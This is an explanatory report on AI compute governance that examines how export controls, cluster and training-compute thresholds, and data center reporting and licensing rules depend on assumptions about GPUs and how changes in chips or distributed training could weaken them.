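# Which AI compute rules would still work if the chips changed: data centers, cloud services and models

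## Compute governance, its levels, and the ways AI hardware could change

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. "Compute" means both that power and the hardware that supplies it. Governments already practise compute governance by restricting exports of AI chips, subsidising public computing facilities, and attaching legal duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of calculation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the general approach and argues that governments can find, count and withhold hardware in ways they cannot with data or code.

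Much of this thinking dates from when most leading developers trained their models on one kind of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU). If something else replaced GPUs, rules that refer to them would work less well. So could rules that don't mention them, because regulators may rely on facts about GPUs to check compliance.

### One training run

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model text in fragments called tokens, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the parameters to produce answers without changing them. Both training and inference require huge numbers of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is measured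 in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The two measures are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look alike.

Accelerators are chips built for this arithmetic. GPUs are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, needs thousands of accelerators at once, so developers connect them with fast network links into a cluster that works as one machine. The cluster normally sits in a data center, a building with the electricity and cooling it needs. Developers don't have to own any of this, because cloud providers rent out compute by the hour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

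Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) gives an unusually full account of one training run. The company trained a base model, MAI-Base-1, on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 GPUs at a single site in its own cloud, Azure. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token, and its main training phase covered 30 trillion tokens.

Those figures allow two separate estimates of the compute. In the first, based on the model, each active parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the corrections. For 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second is based on the chips. Each GB200 has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the measure Microsoft uses. The company got about 20% of that in practice,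 and its figures for lost time imply some 459 productive hours, or 19 days. For 8,192 chips, that gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The two estimates agree closely but require different information. The model-based estimate requires only a description of the model and its data, regardless of the hardware. The chip-based estimate requires the number of chips, their maximum speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and how long they ran.

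### The levels at which a rule can apply

A rule on the chip governs who may buy a given accelerator or what the hardware will do once installed. US export controls work at this level and score chips by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak speed. A rule on the site applies to the building, whose operator might need a licence or have to report to an authority once its power supply exceeds a set number of megawatts. A rule on the cloud service requires the provider to establish who is renting its compute and perhaps for what purpose. Banks must run similar checks on their account holders, so this screening is also called know-your-customer (KYC). A rule on the model applies to the trained system and might require certain tests before release. A rule on the company applies to the developer, whichever models it builds, and might require it to register or publish a safety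 plan.

Microsoft runs the data center and the cloud service and also develops the model. In Marin, an open research project, these roles are split. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the non-profit Open Athena employs the project's full-time engineers, while the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the GPU capacity for its largest model. Whoever operates those GPUs would have to comply with a rule on screening customers, while a rule on testing the model would apply to Open Athena, whose staff might never visit the data center.

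### Four ways the hardware could change

1. Other digital accelerators replace GPUs.
2. Digital chips come to do far more work per watt and per dollar.
3. Analog, photonic or brain-inspired chips come into use, on which an "operation" has no agreed count.
4. Hardware and networking let one training run spread over many small sites.

The shift from GPUs to other digital accelerators is well under way but far from complete. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs. Epoch AI (2026) also notes that Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to customers outside Google, such as the developer Anthropic. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* still gives Nvidia the central place, but it also includes Amazon's Nova Pro, built with both Nvidia hardware and Amazon's own Trainium chips, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan,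 built with both Nvidia hardware and Huawei's Ascend chips.

Developers also move between GPUs and other AI chips in both directions. Marin trained its earlier models on Google TPUs but used GPUs for its large one. Microsoft trained a model on Nvidia's GPUs and then also ran it on its own MAIA-200 hardware. It is hard to tell from outside how far the overall shift has gone, because Epoch's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of the closed ones, as Hugging Face points out.

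Chips keep improving in work per watt and per dollar, and what matters for regulation is the cumulative gain. Microsoft AI reports that MAIA-200 produces over 40% more tokens than a GB200 system within the same rack power budget. The figure is for running the model, so it may not carry over to training, and it comes from the company that makes the chip. Seven successive gains of that size would multiply to about a factor of ten. A run like Microsoft's, which took 8,192 chips, would then need about 820, and a cluster that now fills a large hall would occupy a small part of it.

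The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, with a combined power need above 10 gigawatts. The H100 is an older Nvidia GPU used as the common yardstick. These totals imply very roughly 670 watts per H100 equivalent. A rule with a threshold in megawatts implicitly relies on some such ratio of power to compute.

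Analog, photonic and brain-inspired chips are the most distant prospect of the four. They use physical effects to do arithmetic. In one common analog design, a voltage across a resistor produces a current proportional to the product of two numbers, and currents that meet in a wire add together. Photonic chips do something similar with light. Brain-inspired chips pass pulses between artificial neurons, often only when there is something to pass on, so the amount of activity depends on the data. Two engineers could correctly report very different operation counts for the same chip if one counted the multiplications a digital chip would have needed for the same result and the other counted physical events. For now, GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and the chips of Google, Amazon and Huawei, all of them digital, make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power, Epoch AI estimates.

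The digital alternatives already pose a milder problem. A TPU's operations can be counted, but chips differ in memory and software, so two chips with the same speed on paper may not be equally useful. For this reason, Epoch AI calls its conversions into H100 equivalents approximate, and it considers them most accurate for training.

Spreading a training run over many sites is routine in one form and far behind in another. The obstacle is communication, because conventionally all the accelerators must share their corrections to the model's parameters after every batch of training data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how this works across distant data centers. Each site takes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity, works out its own corrections, exchanges them with the other sites and updates its copy of the model. Over slow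 links, the exchange takes longer than the computing. A family of methods called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) avoids this delay after every batch by letting each site work through many batches before it synchronizes with the others.

The DiLoCo methods now work between a large company's own facilities. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide. In other experiments, Google's team mixed two generations of TPU in one run with no loss of performance, so two of the four changes can happen together. A 12-billion-parameter model is small by frontier standards, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a frontier model trained across many sites, and xAI's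 Grok 3 as an example of one trained at a single site.

The same paper reserves the word "decentralised" for training on compute that a community of contributors provides, with nobody in central charge. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the day. Their compute was growing by about 20 times a year, against 5 times for frontier training, but Epoch still did not expect them to catch up this decade.

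A case between the tech giant and the volunteers is of more interest to regulators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that, with better methods, a developer who needs 100,000 H100s could spread them across 20 data centers of 5,000 each. One owner would still be in charge, but an inspector looking for a single building with 100,000 chips would not find one.

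### Trigger, duty-holder and check

A rule at any of the levels can be analyzed by its trigger, its duty-holder and its check. The trigger is the measurable fact that makes the legal duty apply, such as a number of FLOP, megawatts or dollars, or a test result. The duty-holder is the person or company that must act when the trigger is met. The check is how a regulator could find out that a report is false or missing. It helps to consider these separately because a change of hardware can leave the trigger intact but make the check ineffective, or shift the activity to somebody who is not a duty-holder.

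The EU's AI Act puts additional requirements on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains. This threshold does not depend on the make of chip. For example, Marin's model has 23 billion active parameters and a planned 18 trillion training tokens, so its training would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that total would be the same if Marin had stayed on TPUs.

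Suppose a regulator distrusts a developer's account of its model and tries to check it from the hardware. For the main phase of Microsoft's run, the chip-based estimate was 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. But that estimate relied on Microsoft's statement that it achieved 20% of peak speed. Well-tuned runs often reach 40%, and an outsider who assumed that figure would get 1.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, from the same chips and hours. So although the rule's trigger does not depend on the chips, this way of checking it depends on them heavily. If the chip were analog and had no agreed peak speed in FLOP, the regulator could not make this estimate at all.

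### Five views

People who want AI rules to outlast the GPU disagree about what to regulate. Some would license and inspect data centers, arguing that any hardware able to train a frontier model will still need a building, a power supply and an operator. Others would rely on cloud providers to screen their customers, since a provider knows who is renting its machines whatever chips are in them. A third group would base legal duties on what a model can do in tests, regardless of how much computing went into it. Advocates of registration want a public authority to know, before anything goes wrong, which models exist and who is responsible for them. Still others argue that all these measures fail without control of the chips themselves, because each measure depends on honest reporting and hardware is the one part of the business that is hard to hide.

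## What existing rules assume about chips

All five views have to account for existing rules. US export law makes its assumptions about hardware explicit and even includes a formula for scoring chips. Other rules rely on unstated assumptions, such as that all the machines are in one building.

### How US export law scores a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its list of controlled goods has a category for advanced AI chips, numbered 3A090, and exporters need a licence to send those chips to China and various other countries. What puts a chip in the category is mainly its total processing performance, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives this formula:

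TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest score.

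Nvidia's H100 has a rated peak of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip works twice as fast, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP stays the same. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a chip in the top tier of the category, and the H100's is about three times that.

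A chip with a TPP below 4,800 still falls into the top tier if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A lower tier, with lighter procedures, covers some less dense chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the bureau added density because a buyer could otherwise order a larger number of smaller chips and combine them into something equally powerful.

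The A100, an older Nvidia GPU, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. If a designer split it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664, but the density would still be 6.04 and the chips would still need a licence. If the designer split it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, and 3A090 would not apply at any density. The control thus relies on a guess that networking a great many weak chips is troublesome enough to put buyers off.

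The numbers may have been based on the A100, which is just above both thresholds. The original entry of October 2022 also required that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which is exactly the A100's rated link speed. Nvidia responded by selling China a version called the A800, with slower links and the same arithmetic speed. The 2023 text has no link-speed condition.

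### More than a GPU rule

The category covers more than GPUs, even if its numbers closely match those of a particular GPU. Its notes also list TPUs, neural processors, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, chips designed for a single application, and in-memory processors, which do arithmetic where the data is stored. The same formula is used to score Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

The first version of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), went much further, with a separate clause for "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units. The notes listed examples, including photonic units, brain-inspired spiking units, and units built from memristors (resistors that keep the resistance they are set to). Because an analog signal has no bit length, the clause multiplied the operation rate by 8, so an analog chip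 would have reached the threshold at 600 trillion operations per second.

The drafters had tried to define an analog operation. Under their note, a unit that updates an output from N inputs counted as performing 2N − 1 operations, which fits a weighted sum, since that takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions. But the note also defined every adjustable weight inside the unit as an input. For an analog unit that combines 256 signals using 256 stored weights, the count is 511 if N means only the signals and 1,023 if it includes the weights. A chip could have been above or below the threshold depending on which reading the exporter chose.

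Companies complained more generally that the rule didn't define "operations" and that the industry didn't use the term consistently. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. In October 2023 it replaced all four original clauses, including the analog clause, with the simpler TPP test, which covers chips with "digital processing units".

This leaves it unclear how to calculate TPP for analog chips, even though in-memory processors, some of which are analog, are still among the named examples. For example, an analog chip might perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit inputs, which it converts to voltages, but electrical noise might limit the accuracy of its results to about 4 bits. If the exporter uses the bit length of the inputs, the TPP is 8,000 and the chip needs a licence. If the exporter uses the accuracy of the results, the TPP is 4,000.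 The present definition of bit length refers to the inputs, which favours the higher figure, but an exporter could argue that the analog part of the chip is not a digital processing unit and so has no TPP at all. Under the old clause, the TPP would have been 8,000.

Density has a similar weakness. The area includes only dies (pieces of silicon) with "non-planar" transistors, in which the channel for the current stands up from the surface of the silicon. Manufacturers of leading digital chips have used these transistors since roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. A processor built entirely on an older process has a countable area of zero, so the formula divides by zero. This hardly matters for digital chips, because old processes can't produce a competitive AI accelerator. But photonic chips often use older processes, since their light-carrying structures are much larger than modern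 transistors.

The rules also rely on figures from manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes a chip's speed to be the highest value that its manufacturer advertises. This works for a product with a data sheet, but less well for a chip that a company designs for its own use. As a safeguard, factories that make or package chips must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090 unless they can show otherwise, for instance by estimating that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the bureau reduced the number of ways to overcome that presumption. Counting transistors does not require knowing what a chip computes, so the count would catch an unfamiliar digital design, but only if the chip is made of a great many small transistors.

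### The cluster in Executive Order 14110

TPP corrects for number format, but the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which covered the same hardware at the scale of a whole cluster, did not. The order required companies to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point operations" per second for training AI. The order lasted only until January 2025, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) credits it with showing that such reporting is administratively possible. It is unclear how accurate the reports would have been if a company had been determined to evade them.

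The number of chips needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends on the length of the numbers they process. The GPU in Microsoft's GB200 cluster has a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, and its rated speed doubles each time the length is halved.

| Number format | Peak of one GB200 GPU, operations per second | GB200 GPUs needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40,000 | about 101,000 |
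| 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 20,000 | about 51,000 |
| 4-bit | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 10,000 | no 4-bit mode |

A company with 30,000 GB200 GPUs would be below the threshold at 16 bits and well above it at 8 bits, with the same hardware. By contrast, the TPP of each GPU is 40,000 in every row.

The words "for training AI" may have been meant to deal with this by excluding formats too coarse for training. But which formats are too coarse changes as developers learn to train with shorter numbers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for its V3 model with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's researchers have since trained a 12-billion-parameter model with a 4-bit format. Each such advance tightens a threshold in operations per second without anybody having decided to tighten it. That is a strange way to set policy, even if the result may be welcome because the cluster has become more useful.

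The requirement of a single data center has the opposite effect. The developer who spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 sites has a total peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, twice the threshold, but each site has only a tenth of the threshold, so none is reportable. The network condition would probably exempt the sites too if they communicated at the 2 to 5 gigabits per second that Google used to train across four regions. Morrison Foerster points out that the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips instead adds up TPP across "linked data centers".

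### Counting the operations in a training run

Counting operations over the whole training run avoids some of these difficulties. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that Executive Order 14110 had used for both models and clusters. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task and training favours the better ones. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A model that crosses it is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which is the Act's underlying test.

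Switching number formats does not change such totals for a given training run, because multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one operation, just as multiplying two 32-bit numbers does. It does change how long the run takes. On 8,192 GB200 GPUs running at 40% of their peak for each format, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 14 days at 16 bits and three and a half days at 4 bits. Many more developers can therefore afford to reach the same threshold at 4 bits.

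The US state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, but the AI Act's definition, on its face, covers only floating-point ones. Computers can do neural-network arithmetic with either integers, which are whole numbers, or floating-point numbers, which are stored as a string of digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes, much like scientific notation. The Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", so a developer who used integer hardware for part of a training run could argue that those operations don't count. The argument would probably fail if the Commission looked at the purpose of the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it anyway, but a developer could not make the argument at all under the American wording. The word "assignment" also makes the Act's definition too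 broad, because storing a number would count as an operation, and nobody estimates training compute that way.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how developers should estimate the figure. They allow both methods used earlier for Microsoft's run. The hardware method starts from the chips and their hours of use, and the architecture method, in its simple form, counts six operations per parameter for each training token. The Commission expects an estimate to be accurate within 30%, so a developer could have used either method on that run. The margin matters mainly near the threshold, where an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ could mean a true total just over 10²⁵. Developers should estimate before a large training run begins, when they know the planned size of the model and the amount of data but can only guess what share of the chips' peak speed they will achieve.

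Under the guidelines, the total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data, as well as the main training phase. Counting generated data complicates the architecture method. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, instead of the six needed to train on one, because there are no corrections to work out. If a model with 35 billion active parameters wrote 10 trillion tokens of training material, that would add 7 × 10²³ operations. An outsider who knew only the size of the final training set would miss the compute used to generate text that the developer later discarded.

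Both methods still work if Google's TPUs or other digital accelerators replace GPUs. The hardware method needs the right row of the right chip's data sheet, and a run that mixes two kinds of chip needs a separate calculation for each. Combining the 8-bit peak with a share of peak measured at 16 bits, for example, would give double the right answer. The architecture method doesn't use data sheets, so it avoids this problem. Both methods also still work if chips become more efficient, because the number of chips falls as their speed rises and the product stays the same.

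Spreading a training run over many sites causes more problems for the hardware method than for the architecture method. The developer can still make an honest estimate as easily as before by adding up the logs from every site, but an official with the records of one data center would see only a fraction of the total. The architecture method works the same wherever the tokens were processed, though a regulator would have to trust the developer's token count. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical means of checking such figures.

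Analog and photonic chips have no agreed peak speed, so only the architecture method is left for them. It gives the number of operations a digital chip would have needed for the same model and data, and a regulator could adopt that number as a convention. But the method's factor of 6 assumes that training uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for working backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. Backpropagation accounts for four of the six operations, and some proposals for analog hardware do without it. In equilibrium propagation, for example, a circuit settles once on its own and once more with its output nudged towards the right answer, and the difference between the two states is used to adjust each parameter. The Commission could still apply the factor of 6 as a legal fiction, but because this kind of training has no backward calculation,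 the result would not be an estimate of what the machine did.

One part of the guidelines depends less on the type of chip. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This ratio doesn't require an agreed unit when both runs use the same kind of machine. It becomes awkward to calculate only if the original was trained on GPUs and the modification on hardware whose work isn't measured in FLOP.

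Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold in response to developments such as better algorithms or "increased hardware efficiency". Changing the threshold is the right remedy if chips become cheaper, but it would not help with a chip whose computation can't be expressed as a number to compare with it.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Executive Order 14110 makes the assumption of co-location explicit, while the export rules express it as a volume. In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system with 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second.) That volume is equal to 400 racks of the size given in the definition, standing on 6,400 square feet of floor. As chips get denser, more systems meet the definition because more computing fits into the same space,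 but fewer do if developers spread their machines over many sites. Thresholds in megawatts have a similar problem, since they also assume that a large amount of computing is in one place. The bit lengths in the supercomputer definition are left over from scientific computing. Much AI training now uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a designer who wants a better AI chip has good reason to shift silicon from 64-bit arithmetic to 8-bit and 4-bit circuits. A system could therefore get better at AI while moving further from the legal definition of a supercomputer.

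When a model generates text for a single user, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. Suppose a model has 35 billion parameters, each taking up one byte. Nvidia's H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes per second, enough to read all the parameters and generate a token about 137 times a second. Each token takes only 70 billion operations, which the chip's 8-bit circuits could in principle perform more than 28,000 times a second, so most of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. Serving many users at once uses more of that capacity, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, but memory remains the limit in much AI work.

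TPP does not account for how fast a chip reads memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and the same TPP, but it reads memory over 40% faster. Regulators have gradually added rules that cover memory speed. The export category now also includes high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI accelerators, if a stack moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. For a stack of 100 square millimetres, the threshold is 200 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It lists the H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies.

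DRAM is the kind of memory used in those stacks. Instead of using them, the American company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer and puts fast working memory on the wafer itself. In-memory processors go further and do their calculations in the memory. On its face, a limit on DRAM bandwidth doesn't constrain either design, however quickly it can read its parameters. The TPP limit would still cover a very large digital chip. But a smaller one, with modest peak arithmetic performance and very fast on-chip memory, could stay below both limits and run models better than the people who wrote the rule would expect.

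Limits based on training compute miss more as developers use more of their compute to run models. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations date from a period when developers improved models mostly by training bigger ones for longer. Developers can now also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, and none of that computing goes into the total. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a great deal in what they can do if one runs a thousand times as long on each question. The laws do cover part of this shift, since the EU counts the computing used to generate data for the next model and California counts reinforcement learning. The export rules were also written mainly with training in mind, although the explanation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives equal weight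 to running advanced models.

The rules also assume that the chips that matter for AI are designed or marketed for data centers. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside the export category, whatever their density, if they were neither designed nor marketed for that use. This exempts gaming hardware, and it weakens the controls little as long as frontier training needs thousands of tightly linked accelerators. It would weaken them more if developers learned to make good use of large numbers of scattered consumer chips. The volunteer training runs described earlier already do something similar, but only at about a thousandth of frontier scale, so they are not yet a reason to drop the exemption.

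Finally, some rules assume that chips can be counted, but what counts as a single chip depends on the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that 3A090 applies to the performance of a single chip, while an older category scores a computer by the combined performance of its processors. The GPU in a GB200 system is two dies in one package, so Microsoft's cluster had 8,192 GPUs or 16,384 dies. A Cerebras wafer is one unit, with about 57 times the area of the H100's processor. 3A090 works for both designs because TPP measures performance. A count of the chips at a site would not mean much without a conversion to something like H100 equivalents.

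The policy of January 2026 avoids this problem by limiting exports of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. The limit compares units of the same product, so it does not depend on how powerful each unit is. The policy also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment, so the government no longer has to rely on the manufacturer's published performance figures. The laboratory would still need to know what to measure, and the bureau stopped trying to answer that question for analog chips in 2023.

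The table sets each trigger beside the assumption most likely to fail.

| Rule | Trigger | Hidden assumption | Hardware change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export category 3A090, processors | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | The processor is digital, has a definite bit length and uses modern transistors | Analog, photonic or brain-inspired chips |
| US export category 3A090, memory | More than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | Fast memory comes in separate stacks | Memory on the processor, or computing in memory |
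| US review policy for chip exports to China (2026) | TPP below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | DRAM limits how fast a chip can reach its parameters | Memory on the processor, or computing in memory |
| US definition of a supercomputer | 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, in 41,600 cubic feet | Powerful systems are compact and use long number formats | Training over many sites; chips built for short formats |
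| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, with links above 100 gigabits per second | An operation is worth the same in every format, and large runs stay in one building | Shorter number formats; training over many sites |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations in training | Training is a countable series of digital operations | Analog, photonic or brain-inspired chips |
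| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ floating-point operations in training | The arithmetic of training is floating-point | Integer hardware, on a literal reading; analog, photonic or brain-inspired chips |

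## The case for regulating the site: data center licensing and reporting

People who want to regulate data centers start from the fact that any computer, whatever its chips, uses electricity and turns it into heat. At frontier scale, that requires land, a large grid connection or a private power plant, a cooling system, and permits for most of these. Even a photonic chip would need lasers, memory and ordinary electronics around it. Officials who regulate the building therefore don't have to rewrite the rule whenever the hardware inside changes.

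Sastry and colleagues call this property of compute detectability. Their argument concerns thousands of specialised chips in one large building, but most of it also applies to other hardware. A large data center also takes a long time to build and can't be moved. Its owner has to deal with a planning authority and usually a utility well before the first training run, so the state learns of the project while it is still being planned. Inspectors can also visit the site if something goes wrong later.

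### What an operator would have to do

Advocates often propose reporting and licensing together, but the two give the state very different powers. An operator with only a reporting duty may build and run what it likes as long as it files accurate information, whereas one that needs a license may not run the site until an authority approves it.

To help with AI oversight, a data center's report would have to cover capacity, ownership, main tenants and security. Capacity means the megawatts available to computing equipment, plus any planned expansion. For ownership, the regulator needs to know who ultimately controls the company, since the leaseholder may be a shell company. The main tenants are those renting more than a set share of the power. Security covers who can enter the halls and who can reach the machines over the network, because a thief who copies a trained model's parameters has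 the whole model.

Licensing could work in two stages. Before construction, the operator would submit the planned capacity, the owners and a security plan. If the application were refused at that point, the operator would lose the design work and perhaps a deposit on the land. Before switching on the AI hardware, the operator would show an inspector that the finished site matched the plan. After that, it would have to notify the licensing authority of a new owner, a large new tenant or an expansion, and the authority could attach conditions to the license, such as advance notice of any training run above a certain size.

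Withdrawing a licence is much harder than refusing one. A 50-megawatt site can hold roughly 36,000 H100s, which at $30,000 each would have cost more than $1 billion. Shutting the site down would idle that hardware and could cut off tenants who had no part in the violation, some of whom might be running payroll or hospital records there. The authority could order the utility to disconnect the site, but a site with its own gas turbines could keep running. A regulator whose only sanction was withdrawal would rarely use it, and operators would know that. Regulators could more credibly threaten smaller measures, such as a freeze on new hardware, a ban on new tenants, or an order to shut particular halls once customers have had time to leave.

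### The European Union and Singapore

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centers to report every year if their installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators must state who owns and runs the site, its location, floor area, installed power, and electricity and water use, how much of its energy is renewable, what happens to the waste heat, and how much data the site stores and transmits. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

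The first reports were due in September 2024, but many operators didn't file, and some governments were late in writing the duty into national law. The European Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Operators don't have to name their tenants or describe their workloads, which makes sense for a law about saving energy. For AI oversight, the directive is useful mainly because it has made operators and national authorities used to filing and handling annual reports with a low reporting threshold.

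Singapore rations data center capacity. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their demands on land and electricity. It resumed in 2022 with a competition for a limited amount of capacity, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants. Applicants had to meet an energy efficiency standard and explain what the project would add to the economy. This is licensing, since an operator can't build without an allocation, but the government did not choose applicants based on what models their tenants would train.

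Compute Forecast's *Singapore's AI Data Center Standard* (2026) presents Singapore as a template for compute permits. It points out that an operator with power, cooling and empty racks may still need permission before it serves certain customers. But the US government grants that permission, under the export rule of November 2026.

### Bills in the US Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a bill to require annual reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day. Under the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), operators would report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on their electricity and water use, on-site generation, backup power, pollution, noise and electronic waste. The EPA would first seek corrective action from an operator that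 failed to comply. If no report arrived within six months of the due date, the agency could impose a penalty based on the facilities' size and the length of the delay.

The bill does not set a dollar amount for the penalty, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 2024 version had no power threshold and left reporting voluntary. The mandatory version is not law, but its prospects in the House will improve when Democrats take control in January 2027.

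Under the bill, an AI data center must exceed 50 megawatts and house infrastructure for AI training, inference or deployment at scale, so a 60-megawatt site full of ordinary web servers would be exempt. Facilities count as a single data center if they are on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". If "connected" included network links, the definition would cover a training run spread over distant buildings, but it would also treat almost any two data centers in the country as one. A court would probably read the word in light of "contiguous" and "adjacent" and limit it to physically connected sites.

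Only a separate, one-time EPA study would cover tenants. It would examine ownership and leasing arrangements, along with the choice of models and hardware. The annual reports would include performance per watt and carbon intensity per task, but neither figure would show who was training which models.

Other bills set different thresholds. One would require operators to report to the state on every data center with a peak demand of 25 megawatts or more. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct state regulators to consider making sites above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it. These thresholds make sense for electricity planning, but nobody chose them because a model trained at such a site would be dangerous.

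### The Validated End User program

The closest thing to a site licence for AI is a US trade program for data centers abroad. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security created the Data Center Validated End User status. It covers data centers in countries where advanced chips need a US export licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An approved site can receive the chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

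Applicants must list their current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional. They disclose any dealings with organisations on US blacklists and describe their physical security, network and suppliers. They must also explain how much compute their various end uses need, a disclosure that none of the energy rules requires. The host country's government must give its own assurances. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then assess the application, and the applicant must agree to on-site reviews.

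An approved data center receives a letter setting conditions, which may include a ban on supplying particular countries or organisations with computing power above a set amount. The site reports to the bureau twice a year. It may move the chips between its own approved locations, but it needs separate permission to pass them on to anybody else in the country.

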